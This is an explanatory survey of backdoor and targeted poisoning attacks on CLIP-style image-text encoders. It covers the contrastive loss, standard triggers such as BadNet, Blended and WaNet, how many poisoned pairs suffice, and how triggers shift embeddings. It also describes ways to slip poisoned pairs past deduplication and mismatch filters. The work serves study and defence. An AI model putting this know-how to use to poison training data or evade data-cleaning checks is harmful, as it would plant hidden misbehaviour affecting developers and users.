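# Backdoors in CLIP-style vision-language encoders and what fine-tuning does to them

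## What is a CLIP-style encoder, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

A CLIP-style encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred long, that represents the image or sentence in later computation. The name comes from Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining (CLIP), a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Other systems now contain such encoders. For example, large vision-language models such as LLaVA join CLIP's image encoder to a language model (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024, *Perturb and Recover*).

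The training pairs come from public web pages, and no person reviews them before training. Anyone who can place a few pairs in the collection can therefore influence what the encoder learns. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, which is a learned association between a certain pattern (the trigger) and a class the attacker chose (the target label). The encoder then assigns any image containing the trigger to the target label, but works normally on other images. Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers date from 2017. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of backdoors in encoders trained on images and text together.

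### The contrastive loss

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs $(I_j, T_j)$. The image encoder $f_I$ turns each image into a vector of $d$ numbers, the text encoder $f_T$ turns each caption into a vector of the same length, and the training code scales every vector to length 1. Write $I_j^e$ and $T_j^e$ for the scaled vectors. Their inner product $\langle I_j^e, T_j^e\rangle$ is then the cosine similarity of image and caption, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, a paper on removing backdoors, write the contrastive loss as

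$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j^e, T_j^e\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j^e, T_k^e\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k^e, T_k^e\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j^e, T_k^e\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

In the first fraction, the numerator depends on the similarity between image $j$ and its own caption, and the denominator sums the same quantity over image $j$ paired with every caption in the batch. The fraction is therefore the probability of picking the right caption for the image out of $N$ candidates. The second fraction is the probability of picking the right image for a caption. Minimising the loss raises both probabilities, which pulls matched pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. A batch of 128 pairs, the size in Bansal and colleagues' pretraining runs, yields 16,384 image-caption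 combinations, of which only 128 are matches.

The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature, which training adjusts along with the weights. The lower it is, the more a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Radford and colleagues start it at 0.07 and keep it from falling below 0.01. A caption whose similarity is 0.08 higher than a rival's gets about three times the rival's probability at a temperature of 0.07, and about three thousand times at 0.01.

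The formula doesn't depend on whether a caption is true. If a photo of a dog with a small patch in the corner has the caption "a photo of a banana", the pair enters the numerator like any other, and training moves the embeddings of the photo and the caption closer together.

### A zero-shot example

A trained encoder can classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, usually of the form "a photo of a dog", and embeds each caption. An image is assigned to the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. The similarities below are invented to show the arithmetic for a backdoored encoder whose target label is "banana".

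| Caption | Photo of a dog | Same photo with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| "a photo of a banana" | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Without the trigger, the dog caption matches the image best, and the user has no reason to suspect anything. Adding the trigger makes the banana caption the best match, although the dog is just as visible. The trigger changes only the image embedding, and the three caption embeddings are the same in both columns.

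### Four ways to use the encoder

Zero-shot classification changes no weights and requires only the names of the classes. The wording of the captions affects accuracy, so CLIP's developers wrote a set of 80 caption templates, one of which turns the class name "basketball" into "a toy basketball".

Users who have labelled images often train a linear probe instead. They freeze the image encoder, run their images through it, and fit a single linear layer that maps the embeddings to classes. Carlini and Terzis fit theirs on 50,000 random training images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that most of this research uses for testing. A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, so a backdoor that works zero-shot may not work through a linear probe.

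Supervised fine-tuning also starts from labelled images, but it updates the weights of the image encoder along with a classification layer on top. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard one for classifiers, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct class. Bansal and colleagues train for ten passes over 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 from each class. The result is a classifier for only those classes, so the user can no longer add new classes by naming them in words.

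Contrastive fine-tuning keeps that freedom. It continues the original training on a smaller scale, with the same loss, and changes the weights of both encoders. The user needs image-caption pairs and some reason to believe they are clean. Bansal and colleagues use 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about three million captioned web images. This is 3.3% of the data they trained the encoder on. Singh and colleagues use 250,000 pairs to clean models that started as OpenAI's CLIP, or one pair for every 1,600 in the original training set. Both groups add to the plain contrastive loss. CleanCLIP adds a self-supervised loss that matches each image, and each text, to an altered copy of itself.

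A backdoor's chances of survival differ greatly across the four uses. Zero-shot classification and a linear probe leave the image encoder as the attacker left it. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that deployed systems typically use CLIP in this frozen state. In either kind of fine-tuning, clean data may overwrite the association. Prompt tuning, which *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines, adapts the text prompts and leaves both encoders unchanged. A backdoor introduced at that stage sits mainly in the text embeddings and is a separate problem.

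### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning in general means inserting harmful examples into training data. In targeted poisoning the attacker wants one particular image $x'$ to end up in the wrong class. Carlini and Terzis describe the recipe for the class "basketball". The attacker searches the training set for captions that contain the word, collects them in a caption set $C$, and pairs every one of them with the same image:

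$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{targeted}} = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

The encoder trained on these pairs places $x'$ near captions about basketball. The attacker must choose the image before training but does not have to alter it at test time. The attack does not let the attacker control where the encoder places any other image.

For a backdoor, the attacker takes many different images $x_i$, adds the same trigger $b$ to each (written $x_i \oplus b$), and pairs them with captions about the target label:

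$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{backdoor}} = \{(x_i \oplus b,\ c) : x_i \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{subset}},\ c \in C\}$$

The trigger is the only thing the poisoned images reliably have in common. Once the encoder has learned the association, the attacker can redirect any image, including one that did not exist at training time, by adding the trigger to it. But the association has to generalise from the poisoned images to new ones, and Carlini and Terzis find that this takes many more poisoned pairs than controlling how the model treats a single chosen image.

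### The standard triggers

Four attacks recur in these experiments, all from earlier work on image classifiers. The settings below come from Bansal and colleagues, who poison 1,500 images with each attack and use "banana" as the target label.

- BadNet adds a small patch. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced it with examples such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which made a traffic-sign classifier report a speed limit. In the CLIP version the patch is a square of 16 × 16 pixels of random noise at a random position, about half a percent of the area of a 224 × 224 image. Carlini and Terzis use a checkerboard of the same size.
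- Blended spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. The idea goes back to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who attacked face recognition. Each pixel of the new image is $0.8x + 0.2n$, where $x$ is the original value and $n$ a noise value between 0 and 1.
- WaNet adds no pattern. It warps the image slightly, by shifting pixels according to a grid of small displacements, so that the content stays recognisable and the distortion itself serves as the trigger.
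- The label-consistent attack uses a patch much like BadNet's but leaves the captions alone. The attacker picks images whose captions already contain the word "banana" and adds the patch only to those.

In the BadNet, Blended and WaNet attacks, the caption plainly contradicts the image, and a person who looked at the pair would notice. Label-consistent pairs are harder to detect because the caption fits the image. Bansal and colleagues tried to filter poisoned pairs out of the training data by scoring every pair with a clean CLIP model and flagging those with the lowest image-caption similarity. The filter caught about 65% of the 1,500 BadNet pairs and 54% of the Blended ones, but only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs.

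Attackers aren't limited to these patterns. Singh and colleagues replace the random noise in BadNet and Blended with structured triggers made of stripes, triangles or text, which makes a large difference to methods that try to remove backdoors.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Chen and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the probability that the model assigns a triggered input to the target label. In practice researchers add the trigger to every image in a test set and count. Let $h(x)$ be the class that the model gives to image $x$, $y(x)$ the true class and $t$ the target label. Then

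$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } y(x) \neq t \text{ and } h(x \oplus b) = t}{\text{number of test images with } y(x) \neq t}$$

The condition $y(x) \neq t$ excludes images of real bananas, which a working model should classify as bananas anyway. Some definitions omit this condition, but that changes the result by at most about 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet's validation set, where 50 of the 50,000 images are bananas.

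A model that guessed at random among 1,000 classes would predict "banana" 0.1% of the time, so an ASR of 10% after a cleaning procedure is still about a hundred times the chance rate. A competent clean model has an ASR below chance, and Bansal and colleagues report 0% for OpenAI's original CLIP. The number of classes matters when comparing papers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy test on STL-10 and Imagenette, which have ten classes each, so random guessing alone would give an ASR of 10%.

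ASR measures only which class scores highest. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the banana similarity in the invented example from 0.34 to 0.12 and left the dog caption at 0.13. The photo would count as a failure for the attacker, even though the trigger still raised the banana score above its clean value of 0.10. A low ASR therefore shows that the backdoor no longer decides the outcome on those test images, but it is weaker evidence that the association between the trigger and the target class is gone.

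Each targeted poisoning attack has only one target image, so Carlini and Terzis measure the success rate across models. They train 32 models and report the share that put the chosen image in the wrong class, which means a 40% success rate for targeted poisoning measures something different from a 40% ASR for a backdoor.

Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants it to stay high because a drop might alert the user. Anyone trying to remove the backdoor also wants it to stay high, because ruining the encoder would remove the backdoor but leave the model useless. Clean accuracy depends heavily on the encoder and how it is used. Bansal and colleagues trained their models from scratch on CC3M, and these reach about 19% zero-shot on ImageNet, against 59.6% for OpenAI's CLIP with the same type of image encoder. After supervised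 fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, the CC3M models reach about 41%. That rise comes from training on the test classes and is little evidence about the backdoor.

### Three attackers

The weakest attacker can only add image-caption pairs to the pretraining data. Carlini and Terzis assume this attacker, who has no access to the training code but posts captioned images online and waits for a scraper to collect them. Chen and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who can only add training data can backdoor a face recognition system without knowing the model or seeing the rest of the training set.

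A second attacker downloads a public model, trains it further on poisoned data and republishes it as if it were sound. Gu and colleagues described this danger in 2017 for users who download a model from an online repository and adapt it to their own task. The attacker controls the whole training procedure and could even set weights by hand. Bansal and colleagues tried a simple version on OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 of them with the BadNet trigger. The poisoning rate, or poisoned share of the training set, was 0.3%, though those 1,500 pairs are only 0.05% of all of CC3M. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who also start from a pretrained CLIP, poison 10% of their training images. Attackers who publish a checkpoint can use such rates because nobody else inspects their data, which is almost certainly not possible for someone who slips pairs into a web scrape.

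Experiments sometimes mix the two. Singh and colleagues assume an attacker who only contaminates data, but to save computation they poison pretrained models instead of training from scratch. Their results apply more closely to a victim who fine-tunes CLIP on contaminated pairs, or to a republished checkpoint, than to an encoder poisoned during its original training.

The third attacker also optimises the trigger against a model. BadCLIP, the main example, adjusts the pixels of the patch using the similarities a CLIP model computes between images and the target text, and is designed to keep the poisoned model's weights close to the original ones. Singh and colleagues call such attacks gray-box, and attacks that need no knowledge of the model black-box. They also count WaNet as gray-box, though the settings Bansal and colleagues list for it, a grid size and a warping strength, involve no model.

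All three attackers lose control of the encoder once it is released. They can still submit images that carry the trigger, but they cannot choose the captions a user will write, the labels of a linear probe, or the data and loss of any later fine-tuning. Carlini and Terzis assume this in their threat model, as do Bansal and colleagues, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy likewise give the attacker no access after training. The attacker has to plant the backdoor without knowing which of the four uses the encoder will be put to.

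## How many poisoned image-caption pairs are enough?

An attacker who relies on a web scrape can expect to control only a small share of the training data. In a training set of three million pairs, a handful of poisoned pairs can make the model misclassify one chosen image. A backdoor takes somewhere between 75 and several hundred, and published results differ on where in that range it starts to work. The experiments described below that train backdoored models from scratch use at most three million pairs, while OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million.

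### The first measurements

Carlini and Terzis trained their encoders from scratch with an open-source version of CLIP. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They trained for 30 epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 1,024 pairs, using CC3M and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, another collection of captioned web images. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

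For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a random image from CC3M's validation set and a random ImageNet class, then inserted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. With three pairs in CC3M, or 0.0001% of the data, the model put the image in the chosen class 40% of the time in zero-shot classification. In YFCC, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis compare these results with an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images. That attack needed a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a thousand times the rate in CC3M.

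Targeted poisoning needs so few pairs because the encoder only has to memorise them. The test image is also in the training data, where the encoder sees it 90 times over 30 epochs with a caption about the wrong class. Carlini and Terzis argue that contrastive models are especially vulnerable to this because the gap between their performance on training data and on new data is larger than for supervised classifiers.

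They also conclude that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. But at the same poisoning rate, with five times as many poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded half as often on YFCC as on CC3M. If each figure is based on 32 models, though, the 95% confidence intervals are about 25% to 58% for CC3M and 9% to 35% for YFCC. The difference may be noise, since these intervals overlap.

Backdoors take far more compute to measure than poisoned target images, because in this design one model can hold many such images but only one backdoor. Carlini and Terzis therefore trained 32 new models for each of three poisoning rates, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per model, or almost 10,000 GPU-hours in total. The trigger was the checkerboard patch, always in the upper left corner in both training and testing. With 300 poisoned pairs, a rate of 0.01%, about 50% of triggered images went to the target class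 zero-shot, though backdoors that worked zero-shot did not always work with a linear probe. The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, which would be 15 pairs, but its plot starts at 150 pairs, or 0.005%, and the plot is probably right.

### Placement, patch size and model size

Repeating that experiment for every variable took too much compute, so Carlini and Terzis switched to the backdoor z-score. It measures, in standard deviations, how much more similar the embeddings of two triggered images are than those of two ordinary images. (Their printed formula divides by the variance, but the values they report fit the standard deviation.) The z-score varies less between training runs than the ASR does, which let them use 8 models per setting instead of 32. They show that more similar images are more likely to end up in the same class, but they give no conversion from z-score to ASR,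 so a z-score of 5 in these ablations can't be compared directly with a 95% ASR from another paper.

They first varied the position of the patch, expecting a fixed corner to be easier to learn than a random position. With 75 poisoned pairs it was, as the corner patch reached a z-score of 2.5 while the randomly placed patch stayed near zero. Adding more pairs helped the random patch far more, and above about 300 pairs it had the higher z-score. Random placement also gives the attacker a backdoor that works wherever the patch appears at test time, whereas a backdoor trained on the corner weakens when the patch moves. The 50% success rate above comes from the corner patch, so several hundred pairs with randomly placed patches may do better.

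With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect, but a 4 × 4 patch, about 0.03% of the image, worked. A 16 × 16 patch worked significantly better. Larger patches brought no clear gain, and the effect may have declined at 32 × 32.

Larger image encoders were easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis could not scale up from their 29-million-parameter encoder, so they tested smaller ones. Encoders with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million the outcome varied widely between runs, with a z-score of 5.4 in one and 0.3 in another, and at 30 million every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. This suggests that a small encoder lacks the capacity to learn a rare association on top of its main task. The result is weaker evidence about encoders much larger than 30 million parameters, where capacity is unlikely to be the limit.

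### The 2023 result with 75 pairs

Two years later Bansal and colleagues also poisoned CC3M and trained from scratch with a ResNet-50, but their attack success rates were much higher. Before any cleaning, the rate was 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs, 98.1% with 300 and 99.94% with 1,500. The rate at 300 pairs is about twice what Carlini and Terzis measured.

The results conflict more sharply at 75 pairs. Bansal and colleagues put the patch at a random position in each image, and their encoder classified almost every triggered image as "banana". Carlini and Terzis also placed the patch randomly but found a z-score near zero, so their encoders had apparently not learned to recognise it at all.

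The two set-ups differ in many ways:

| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 30 | 64 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Trigger (16 × 16 pixels) | checkerboard | random noise |
| Captions of poisoned pairs | captions from the training set that mention the target | written for the attack, such as "a photo of a banana" |
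| Target label | random ImageNet class | "banana" |
| Models per setting | 32 (8 in the ablations) | 1 |

The number of epochs alone cannot explain the gap. The encoder with the stronger backdoor was trained on poisoned pairs about half as many times as the other, 4,800 times (75 pairs over 64 epochs) compared with 9,000 (300 pairs over 30 epochs).

Batch size and epochs together create a bigger difference in the number of weight updates. Bansal and colleagues' training works out to about 1.5 million updates, and Carlini and Terzis's to about 88,000. More updates at a higher learning rate, with a different optimiser, could well make a model fit rare examples more closely.

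The captions may matter too. An attacker who uses sentences like "a photo of a banana" ties the trigger directly to the text later used for zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis avoided this in their backdoor experiments because it assumes that the attacker knows how the user will phrase the captions. But ordinary captions also work when there are enough poisoned pairs. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, a paper on protecting CLIP during pretraining, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) took their poisoned captions from the training data and chose target classes at random. Their undefended CC3M model still reached an ASR of 100% after 48 epochs with a BadNet rate of 0.05%, or about 1,500 pairs.

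The gap has no tested explanation, because none of these papers changes one setting at a time to see which closes it. Chance may also have affected the 2023 figures, which come from one model per setting. But a defender should probably plan for the lower number, because one successful run with 75 pairs shows that 75 can be enough.

Papers disagree about other triggers too. Yang and colleagues used a rate of 0.15% for Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack because, they write, these attacks otherwise failed. Bansal and colleagues got all three to work at 0.05%, with ASRs of 99.45%, 99.17% and 83.58%. Singh and colleagues then trained one model from scratch on a million CC3M pairs, using poisoned images that Yang's group supplied. They give the Blended poisoning rate as 0.05% and report an ASR of 91.3%. The minimum number of pairs seems to depend heavily on the training recipe, which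 an attacker who only posts images cannot choose.

### Count or rate?

Suppose 300 poisoned pairs are enough to backdoor an encoder trained on CC3M. For a training set of 400 million pairs, the attacker would still need only 300 if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, but 40,000 if it depends on their share of the training set.

Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and shrank the rest of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score was nearly the same at every dataset size from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the z-score matched the 300-pair result until the dataset reached 1 million pairs, then dropped at 2 million and 3 million.

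The results suggest that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned pairs, and that this threshold rises with the size of the dataset. Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned pairs explains the results alone, because 300 pairs did not work far better among 50,000 than among 3 million, and 75 pairs became less effective as the dataset grew. For the corner patch, 75 pairs were enough in a dataset of one million but not in one of two million. If the threshold grew in proportion to the dataset, it would lie between 15,000 and 30,000 pairs at CLIP's scale. If it grew more slowly, it could be a few hundred. One observed crossing of the threshold isn't enough to tell how fast it grows.

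The number of poisoned pairs plausibly matters more than their share of the dataset because training ran for 30 epochs at every dataset size, so the encoder always trained on each poisoned pair 30 times. Adding clean images also provides few examples that contradict the association, since clean images don't contain the trigger. If a developer used a larger dataset but fewer epochs, the encoder would train on each poisoned pair fewer times, and more pairs might be needed. The ablations do not vary the number of epochs.

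Bansal and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million. The ASRs were 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94%, which confirms that a sixfold change in the poisoning rate makes little difference when the number of poisoned pairs is large. But all three results are too close to the maximum to show where the threshold is. The same experiment with 75 pairs would have been more useful.

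Yang and colleagues instead held the poisoning rate constant and changed the dataset. With BadNet at a rate of 0.05%, the ASR was 100% on both CC3M and a random million-pair subset of it, but only 31.0% on MSCOCO and 1.3% on Visual Genome, two smaller sets of captioned images. A fixed rate means fewer poisoned pairs in a smaller dataset, so these results fit the idea that a backdoor requires some minimum number of poisoned pairs, but they are weak evidence because the datasets also differ in content. The poisoned images all came from CC3M's validation set, which resembles the rest of CC3M more than it resembles MSCOCO or Visual Genome. The type of trigger also mattered. At three times that rate, Blended reached 95.3% on MSCOCO and 90.3% on Visual Genome, whereas WaNet reached 7.6% and 18.6%.

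Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, propose another defence for pretraining and report undefended results on the same datasets. They give a backdoor rate of 5% for MSCOCO, a hundred times the BadNet rate of Yang and colleagues, but report the same BadNet ASR of 31.0%. Several of their other undefended figures also match the earlier paper exactly, so it is hard to treat the undefended results as independent measurements.

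### Poisoning a model that is already trained

An attacker can also backdoor a pretrained CLIP model. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model on partly poisoned data for 5 epochs, the attack success rate rose to 94.6%, and zero-shot accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

The 1,500 poisoned pairs are 0.3% of the 500,000 in the fine-tuning set, but less than 0.0004% of the 400 million that OpenAI used to train the original model. The second figure is a misleading estimate of what a web attacker needs, because the poisoned pairs came last, in a small dataset, and no clean training followed. If the same pairs had been among the original 400 million, there would have been about 800 times as much clean data, and the experiment cannot show whether the backdoor would still have formed.

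Singh and colleagues used the same approach with less poisoned data. Their standard recipe fine-tunes OpenAI's CLIP for 5 epochs on 400,000 pairs from CC3M, of which 2,000 (0.5%) are poisoned. With a ResNet-50 encoder and a striped patch as the trigger, this gives an ASR of 99.8%. With only 200 poisoned pairs (0.05%), the ASR was still 92%. Each poisoned pair appears only five times, so an already trained encoder can learn the association from about 1,000 presentations.

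The number also depends on the encoder and the trigger. At the 0.5% rate, Blended with random noise reached an ASR of 99.4% on the ResNet-50 but only 50.9% on ViT-B/32, a transformer-based CLIP image encoder. Replacing the noise with faint stripes raised the ASR on ViT-B/32 to 99.8%. For ViT-L/14, a larger transformer encoder, Singh and colleagues used a rate of 1% and trained for 8 epochs, because 5 epochs did not bring both triggers they tried above 95%. The experiments differ too much to tell whether this contradicts the finding that larger models are easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis trained small convolutional networks from scratch, while Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer on higher-resolution images, with the learning-rate schedule they had used for smaller encoders.

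The main results for backdoor attacks with no defense applied are below. Where a paper gives only a poisoning rate, the number of poisoned pairs is the rate times the size of the dataset.

| Source | Starting point | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Rate | Trigger | Zero-shot ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | scratch | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | checkerboard in corner | about 50% |
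| Bansal and colleagues | scratch | 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | noise patch | 95.26% |
| Bansal and colleagues | scratch | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | noise patch | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | scratch | 500,000 | 1,500 | 0.3% | noise patch | 99.73% |
| Yang and colleagues | scratch | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | BadNet patch | 100% |
| Singh and colleagues | scratch | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | Blended | 91.3% |
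| Bansal and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP | 500,000 | 1,500 | 0.3% | noise patch | 94.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP | 400,000 | 200 | 0.05% | striped patch | 92% |

The largest from-scratch backdoor runs covered here use 3 million pairs, less than 1% of CLIP's training set. The largest targeted poisoning run is the YFCC experiment, with 15 million. Compute is the obvious obstacle to larger runs. Carlini and Terzis needed about 600 GPU-hours for each YFCC model. At that rate, training one model on 400 million pairs would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, and training 32 models for a single setting would take about half a million. Claims about how many poisoned pairs would backdoor an encoder of CLIP's size during its original training are therefore extrapolations over two orders of magnitude in dataset size.

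### Placing the pairs on the web

Attacks on supervised learning that leave the labels correct typically poison around 1% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis estimate that a comparable attack on CLIP's dataset would mean modifying a million images, which they consider unrealistic. They studied attacks that use between 100 and 10,000 images. Their attack requires little technical skill beyond posting images online. But they added the poisoned pairs to the dataset themselves, so their experiments don't measure how many posted images a scraper would collect.

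The best-known evidence that an outsider can get content into datasets of the relevant size is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). According to Singh and colleagues, Carlini's group gained control of a fraction of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public web datasets with hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, at low cost. This leaves open whether an encoder trained on that content would learn a backdoor, and whether that depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset. A share of 0.01% of LAION-400M would be 40,000 pairs, while 75 pairs would be less than 0.00002%.

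Poisoned pairs that are scraped must also get past automated cleaning. Developers commonly remove exact duplicates, which could catch a targeted attack that repeats one image many times. Carlini and Terzis report that adding slight noise to the image or changing a few words in the caption evades such filters without weakening the attack.

Filters that detect mismatched images and captions are a more serious obstacle, but partial filtering may not be enough. The filter that Bansal and colleagues tried missed about 530 of their BadNet pairs, far more than the 75 that had worked in their other experiment. Even after they trained the model to unlearn the pairs the filter had flagged, the ASR was 99.89%. Yang and colleagues used a stricter method. They first train on images and captions separately, so that poisoned images don't move towards their false captions. They then apply the contrastive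 loss only to pairs whose image and caption already match well, and gradually admit more. This reduced the BadNet ASR on CC3M from 100% to 0%. An attacker's chances at web scale thus depend on the developer's filtering and training as well as on how many pairs the attacker can place.

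## What does the poison change inside the encoder?

Poisoning changes the image encoder so that it embeds almost any image carrying the trigger close to captions about the target label. The triggered images form a tight cluster, often far from where the same images would lie without the trigger. Work from 2025 and 2026 has started to locate this change within the network, and the findings help explain why a backdoor can survive later training on clean data.

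### Why the image encoder has to change

An ordinary classifier can fit a poisoned example with a false label only by changing its response to the image. Contrastive training can fit a poisoned pair by moving the image embedding towards the caption embedding, moving the caption embedding towards the image embedding, or both. Carlini and Terzis point out that this makes contrastive models harder to poison than classifiers, because the attacker cannot choose which encoder changes.

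The attacker needs the image encoder to change, because the trigger has no effect on caption embeddings. If training moved the banana captions towards photos of dogs and cars, the model would start to classify clean photos as bananas, and adding the trigger would make no difference. A change in the text encoder also couldn't affect a linear probe or a classifier made by supervised fine-tuning.

Varied captions make the image encoder easier to change than the text encoder. To fit a targeted attack, the text encoder would have to move the embedding of every caption about basketball, while the image encoder has to move only one image's embedding. In a backdoor attack, the image encoder only has to learn a response to the trigger.

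The gradient of the contrastive loss shows how the association builds up. For image $j$, the part of the loss that matches images to captions pushes the image embedding in the direction

$$T_j^e - \sum_{k} p_{jk}\,T_k^e$$

where $p_{jk}$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to caption $k$ for that image. The embedding moves towards its own caption and away from the captions the model currently prefers. Over hundreds of poisoned pairs, the details that distinguish one basketball caption from another tend to cancel out, while the direction they share adds up. The details of the photos also tend to cancel out, but the trigger is present every time.

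Captions copied from the training set are also constrained by their original pairs, which stay in the data. Moving one of these captions towards a poisoned image would increase the loss on the caption's real image.

Carlini and Terzis argue that varied captions play a role but do not test them against a single repeated caption. The captions may not need to vary much, since the 75-pair backdoor of Bansal and colleagues used captions written around the class name. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) describe the benefit slightly differently in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. They write that varied captions ensure that the poison changes the image encoder itself instead of the projection layers, which map each encoder's output into the shared embedding space. Where the backdoor is stored matters for any system that takes image features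 from before the projection, because a backdoor stored only in the projection layers would not affect it.

Attackers can also target the text side. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao et al., 2025) poisons the captions during pretraining and reports a backdoor success rate of up to 98.68%. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) distinguishes among attacks on image representations, attacks that enter through text, and attacks that exploit the link between the two encoders. The measurements below concern triggers in images.

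### How far triggered images move

Carlini and Terzis measured the similarity between different images in an encoder trained with 300 poisoned pairs. Two ordinary ImageNet images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which rose to about 0.78 when both carried the trigger.

For a large group of vectors of length 1, the average similarity between pairs equals the squared length of the group's mean vector. A similarity of 0.78 therefore means that triggered images have an average cosine of about 0.88 with the centre of their cluster, or an angle of roughly 28 degrees. For ordinary images, the angle is about 72 degrees. The trigger dominates the embedding, but the rest of the image still has some influence.

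Written out, the backdoor z-score is

$$z = \frac{\text{mean}\,\langle f_I(u \oplus b), f_I(v \oplus b)\rangle - \text{mean}\,\langle f_I(u), f_I(v)\rangle}{\text{sd}\,\langle f_I(u), f_I(v)\rangle}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are random images and sd is the standard deviation. According to the paper's text, the rise of 0.68 equals five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. The printed definition divides by the variance instead, which would give a score of about 37.

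The z-score does not involve the target label, so triggered images could cluster far from every banana caption and still score highly. A clean encoder might also produce more similar embeddings for two images because both contain the same patch. That effect is probably small, since encoders that failed to learn the backdoor scored close to zero on images with the patch.

Bansal and colleagues instead compared each image with its own triggered copy. They took 500 images from ImageNet's validation set, added the Blended trigger and averaged the distance

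$$d = 2 - 2\cos(I^e, \hat{I}^e)$$

where $I^e$ is the embedding of the original and $\hat{I}^e$ that of the copy. This is the squared distance between two vectors of length 1. It is 0 for identical embeddings and 2 for perpendicular ones.

In an encoder trained on clean data, $d$ was 0.4, a cosine of 0.80. The copy stayed close to the original but shifted somewhat, because the noise makes up a fifth of every pixel value. In the poisoned encoder, $d$ was 1.62, a cosine of 0.19, so the copy was hardly closer to its original than two unrelated photos were to each other in Carlini and Terzis's encoder. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the poisoned model disregards all information about the true label. The distance alone doesn't establish this, because an embedding can move far and still retain some information about the original image.

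A backdoor can also work with a much smaller shift. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing backdoored encoders, measured two attacks on the transformer encoder ViT-B/32. BadCLIP uses an optimised patch, while BadVision spreads an optimised, imperceptible pattern over the whole image. The average cosine between an image and its triggered copy was 0.309 for BadCLIP and 0.548 for BadVision, yet both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

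| Source | Encoder | Images compared | Cosine | $2 - 2\cos$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | poisoned | two ordinary images | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Carlini and Terzis | poisoned | two triggered images | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Bansal and colleagues | clean | image and copy with Blended trigger | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Bansal and colleagues | poisoned | image and copy with Blended trigger | 0.19 | 1.62 |
| Wang and colleagues | poisoned | image and copy with BadCLIP trigger | 0.31 | 1.38 |
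| Wang and colleagues | poisoned | image and copy with BadVision trigger | 0.55 | 0.90 |

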